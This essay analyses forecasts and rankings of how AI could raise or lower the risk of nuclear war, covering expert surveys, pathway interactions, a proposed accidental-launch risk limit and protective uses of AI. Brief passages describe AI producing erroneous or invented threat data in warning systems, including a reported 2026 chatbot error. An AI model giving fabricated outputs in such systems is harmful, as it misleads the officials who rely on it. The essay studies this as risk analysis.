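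Earlier forecasts do little to settle the matter. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that was the more likely outcome by their estimate.

A median also hides how far apart the individual answers are. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 specialists and forecasters estimated how hypothetical crises in 2029 would escalate. They disagreed profoundly about both the numbers and the most likely routes to nuclear use. The paper also cites a March 2022 exercise in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

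Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events before 2030 would change people's forecasts. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan, and would multiply the forecast by 2.3 if it did. The median expert gave only a 1.3% chance that a state would launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and would triple the forecast if one did. On these figures, learning that there would be no invasion would lower the forecast from 5% to about 2.8%, while learning that there would be no mistaken launch would lower it only to about 4.9%.

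This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different sets of people, and only 36 experts gave usable answers about the effect of an invasion. The two events also overlap, since a mistaken launch is more likely during a war. Still, the result suggests that these experts attribute much more of the danger to a conventional war that escalates than to a false alarm by itself. AI that made such a war more likely or harder to contain could therefore matter more than an error in peacetime warning software.

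### How much of the risk AI adds

One question in the study concerned a measure under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in NC3 and suspend the use of high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut it by 7%.

The experts' answer, a 20% reduction in risk, implies that a catastrophe is about 25% more likely without the measure than with it (1/0.8 = 1.25). The superforecasters' answer implies about 8%. These figures leave out AI in conventional forces, forged videos and the other four nuclear-armed states, so AI's full contribution could be larger. But a joint review might also uncover faults unrelated to AI, and some of the reduction may come from fixing those.

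Rethink Priorities offers the only estimate meant to isolate AI's whole contribution. The estimate, which is one author's judgment, is that AI makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely than it would otherwise be. This is a relative increase, so a 10% chance without AI would become 13%, not 40%.

The 25% and 30% estimates measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that they agree. The 25% is for a single measure's effect on wars that kill more than 10 million people, while the 30% covers every AI pathway and nuclear wars of any size. The 30% is also one researcher's judgement, made without a formal model. It dates mostly from 2022, before the rapid advance of large language models, and assumes that nobody develops transformative AI.

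That assumption may not hold for long. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and AI experts between April and July 2026. Their median forecast for the arrival of AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032.

The newest forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot replace the older estimate, because they do not separate nuclear war from other disasters such as engineered pandemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 26% of respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by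 2050 at 10% or more.

Forecasters have also estimated how likely states are to put modern AI into nuclear systems. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported a median 20% chance that a neural network would be an essential part of American NC3 by 2028 and that the public would know of it by 2038. The figure for China was 15%. The forecasters thought China was more likely to adopt such a network but less likely to let it become known, so the United States ranks higher only if secret systems are excluded. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adopting it and a 35% chance that this would become public, compared with 70% and 15% for China.

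### Rankings and what they measure

Most lists of AI pathways, including the Bulletin's, do not rank them. The few rankings that exist use different measures, and the order changes with the measure.

Rethink Priorities ranks the pathways by how much they add to the probability of nuclear war. It attributes about 45% of the risk AI adds to threats against second-strike forces and 30% to delegating launch decisions to AI. A degraded information environment accounts for another 20%, and autonomous conventional weapons for 5%. It gives autonomous weapons little weight partly because they tend to operate where communications are poor, which would slow any chain of escalation before it reached nuclear forces.

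Second-strike forces probably rank first more because leaders fear losing them than because they would actually be lost, since the author doubts that AI will undermine deterrence. The forecasting study gives this pathway less support, because the median expert and the median superforecaster would not change their forecasts if missile submarines became significantly easier to detect. That does not rule out other threats in the same category, such as cyberattacks and the tracking of missile trucks.

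Another pair of researchers at Rethink Priorities scored technologies on three measures. Aird and Aldred, in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, define importance as a development's effect on the odds and consequences of nuclear conflict, if it happens. Likelihood refers to the coming decade or decades. Steerability is how far well-meaning outsiders could influence the technology, mainly by influencing the US government. These are some of their scores:

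| Development | Importance | Likelihood and closeness | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection of submarines and launchers | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium/low |
| Cyberattack or defence | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium |
| General advances in AI | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium |
| Autonomous weapons | Medium | Medium/high | Medium |
| More AI in NC3 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
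| Hypersonic weapons | Medium/low | Medium/high | Medium/low |

Better detection ties for first on importance and for last on steerability. AI in NC3 scores lower on importance and likelihood but higher on steerability. By these scores, detection is the greater concern, but someone choosing what to work on might prefer AI in NC3. The scores don't justify finer distinctions, because Aird and Aldred call them very quick, rough guesses, and their likelihood column mixes how probable a development is with how soon it might come.

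Tkeshelashvili and colleagues provide the newest ranking. Of their respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, and 42 answered the nuclear questions. Asked to choose the top three AI-related risks to nuclear weapons systems, 62% chose erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations, 62% chose automation bias under time pressure, and 52% chose the difficulty of understanding how the AI reached its output. The 62% and 52% figures differ by only four people, so the order of these three risks means little.

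The same survey produced different rankings when the questions were broader. For military AI as a whole, the top concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control. For national security as a whole, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries in their top three, ahead of automated disinformation at 51%. It is unclear from these answers whether respondents ranked dangers by how likely they were, how harmful they would be or how soon they might occur. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey.

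Ranking the pathways by ease of prevention gives yet another order. Williams and colleagues asked experts how much various policies would reduce the risk and how likely governments were to adopt them. The table multiplies the two medians to give a rough expected reduction in risk for the three policies the experts thought most effective.

| Policy | Experts: effect × chance of adoption | Superforecasters: effect × chance of adoption |
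|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in NC3 | 20% × 20% = 4.0% | 7% × 9% = 0.6% |
| A secure crisis communications network for leaders | 25% × 15% = 3.8% | 15% × 10% = 1.5% |
| Reviews of safeguards against unintended use | 20% × 15% = 3.0% | 10% × 7% = 0.7% |

Experts thought the communications network would have the largest effect, but accounting for the chance of adoption puts the limits on AI narrowly first. Superforecasters' estimates still put the network well ahead after the same adjustment, with the limits on AI last.

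No published ranking uses severity alone. Such a ranking would probably put an attempt to disarm a large nuclear power near the top, since it would involve hundreds of warheads. A misunderstanding in a regional crisis might end with a single explosion, although nobody could be sure that it would stop there. A ranking by how soon each pathway could occur would put bad information higher. According to CNN's sources, a chatbot's mistake already set American forces in motion in 2026, whereas finding every submarine may take decades, if it is possible at all.

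### How the pathways feed one another

One pathway can easily make another worse, though rankings treat them as separate. An arms race can lead a government to deploy untested warning software just as fear of losing its hidden missiles is pushing it towards launch on warning. Officers then face more false alarms with less time to check them, which may lead them to defer to the software. If a conventional attack has also destroyed some of their satellites, they may lack the second sensor that would have exposed a mistake.

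Some of these links have better evidence than others. Russia's decision to build a new silo missile suggests that fear of losing hidden weapons can push a state towards faster launch. The arithmetic of false alarms shows why a forged or mistaken report can make officers more likely to believe a faulty sensor. The link from haste to deference is plausible but less well tested. In the experiment modelled on the 1983 alarm, every participant had 105 seconds per crisis, so the results do not show how more time would have affected their decisions.

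The two leading answers to the nuclear question in the 2026 survey, erroneous AI output and automation bias, also belong to a single chain of events. The erroneous output creates a false belief, and automation bias stops people from correcting it. Neither can cause a mistaken launch without the other, unless people fail to catch the error for some other reason, so it would make little sense to ask which is more dangerous.

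The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a false signal of attack arises in 2% of crises, and officials fail to catch it 2% of the time. The chance that a crisis produces an uncaught false signal is then 2% × 2%, or 0.04%. If misinformation raised the first figure to 10%, or haste raised the second to 10%, that chance would be five times as high, at 0.2%.

| Conditions | False signal arises | Officials fail to catch it | Joint risk per crisis |
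|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Misinformation only | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Haste only | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Each problem alone adds 0.16 percentage points, but together they add 0.96. Someone who studied them separately would expect an increase of only 0.32. The other 0.64 points, two thirds of the actual increase, come from their interaction.

Ranking misinformation and haste separately would therefore be misleading. Misinformation adds 0.16 percentage points to the risk in a calm crisis and 0.8 in a hurried one, so its importance depends on haste. When both are present, removing either one would cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, a reduction of 80%. The two reductions add up to 160%, so they cannot be shares of one total. The percentages from Rethink Priorities add up to 100%, so they cannot reflect this overlap and may understate how much a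 government would gain by fixing a single weakness.

If two pathways could each lead to war without the other, such as a false alarm and a deliberate first strike, their risks roughly add rather than multiply. Some pathways might offset each other. If a flood of forgeries made officials so skeptical that they missed only 0.4% of false signals, the joint risk would fall back to 0.04% (10% × 0.4%). The example leaves out the danger that the same skepticism could make officials dismiss a genuine offer to negotiate. A missed false signal would also lead to nuclear war only if a leader acted on it.

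### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Regulators in some safety-critical industries limit the combined risk from all dangers, so they don't have to rank them. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to do the same for NC3. As an example, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

Their model is nuclear power regulation. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that reactor accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once per million years of operation. Such a rule sets the result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. The commission gives the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. This approach would suit NC3, because states have different systems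 and AI changes too quickly for a fixed list of safeguards.

Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each way that people or machines might stop it. Suppose an AI invents threat data once every ten years. Other systems fail to correct the error 1% of the time, operators fail to notice it 1% of the time, and a leader acts on it 1% of the time. The yearly risk is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million. But if the operators rely on a summary written by the same AI, they might miss half of its errors. The yearly risk would then be 50 times as high, or 1 in 200,000, even with a human still in the loop.

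The main objection is still that nobody can measure the probability of such rare events. Confirming the proposed limit from experience would take about 30 million years without an accident. Reactor engineers cannot wait for disasters either, but they can test pumps and valves thousands of times and combine the results, whereas nobody can run such tests on how a frightened president would act. The Carnegie Endowment adds that forecasters lack the data they normally use to calibrate their estimates.

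Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failures, and that states may never be able to quantify the risk with confidence. They reply that trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

Another difficulty is that, if the forecasts are even roughly right, today's systems would fail the test with or without AI. The median expert's 1.3% chance of a mistaken launch before 2030 comes to about 0.2% a year, more than 20,000 times the proposed limit. The superforecasters' 0.1% works out to more than 1,000 times the limit. These figures cover all nine nuclear-armed states together, but dividing them by nine would still leave them far above the limit. The forecasters may well be wrong, since few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million.

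Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, would be easier to apply. Engineers could test the old and new systems on the same realistic simulated faults and reject the new one if it let more errors through.

### Uses of AI that lower the risk

Such a comparison would count the errors AI prevents, which the published rankings mostly leave out. Rethink Priorities excludes risk-lowering uses from its 30%. Aird and Aldred included them in a few importance scores, such as the one for more accurate nuclear weapons, but did not set out to examine risk-lowering uses.

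Separately from their ranking, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to weigh the risks of putting current and near-term AI into NC3 against the benefits. Half of the 42 respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 21% had a positive view and 29% were neutral or undecided. In the full survey, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce the risk. Respondents were giving opinions about the direction of the effect, not its size.

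Respondents saw the clearest benefit in verification, such as monitoring nuclear tests and checking whether states obey arms control agreements. They also hoped for better warning and a clearer picture of events. They had some trust in current AI for protective functions within NC3, but very little for command authority.

The forecasting study provides indirect evidence about the net effect. In it, 78% of the experts thought that the proposed limits on AI in NC3 would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the rest expected no effect. No superforecaster expected the limits to increase the risk either. Anyone who believed that high-risk AI prevented more disasters than it caused should have predicted an increase. But the limits would have suspended only high-risk models, so the answers provide little evidence about safer uses such as maintenance or a second check on warnings.

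A reliable second check would be most valuable in the worst crises. Suppose AI made officials in the earlier example five times less likely to miss a false signal. In a calm crisis, this would cut the joint risk from 0.04% to 0.008%, a reduction of 0.032 percentage points. In a crisis with both misinformation and haste, it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, a reduction 25 times as large. This assumes the AI would work equally well in both cases, but it would be most likely to fail in a crisis full of new kinds of forgery.

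If AI helped protect retaliatory forces, it would again reduce the risk from more than one pathway, because leaders who trusted those forces to survive could take more time to check a warning.

If AI's harmful uses make nuclear war 30% more likely, its helpful uses would have to reduce that higher risk by about 23% to cancel the increase. Measures that don't involve AI could also offset the increase. The median expert in the forecasting study thought a secure crisis communications network would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, but gave it only a 15% chance of adoption.
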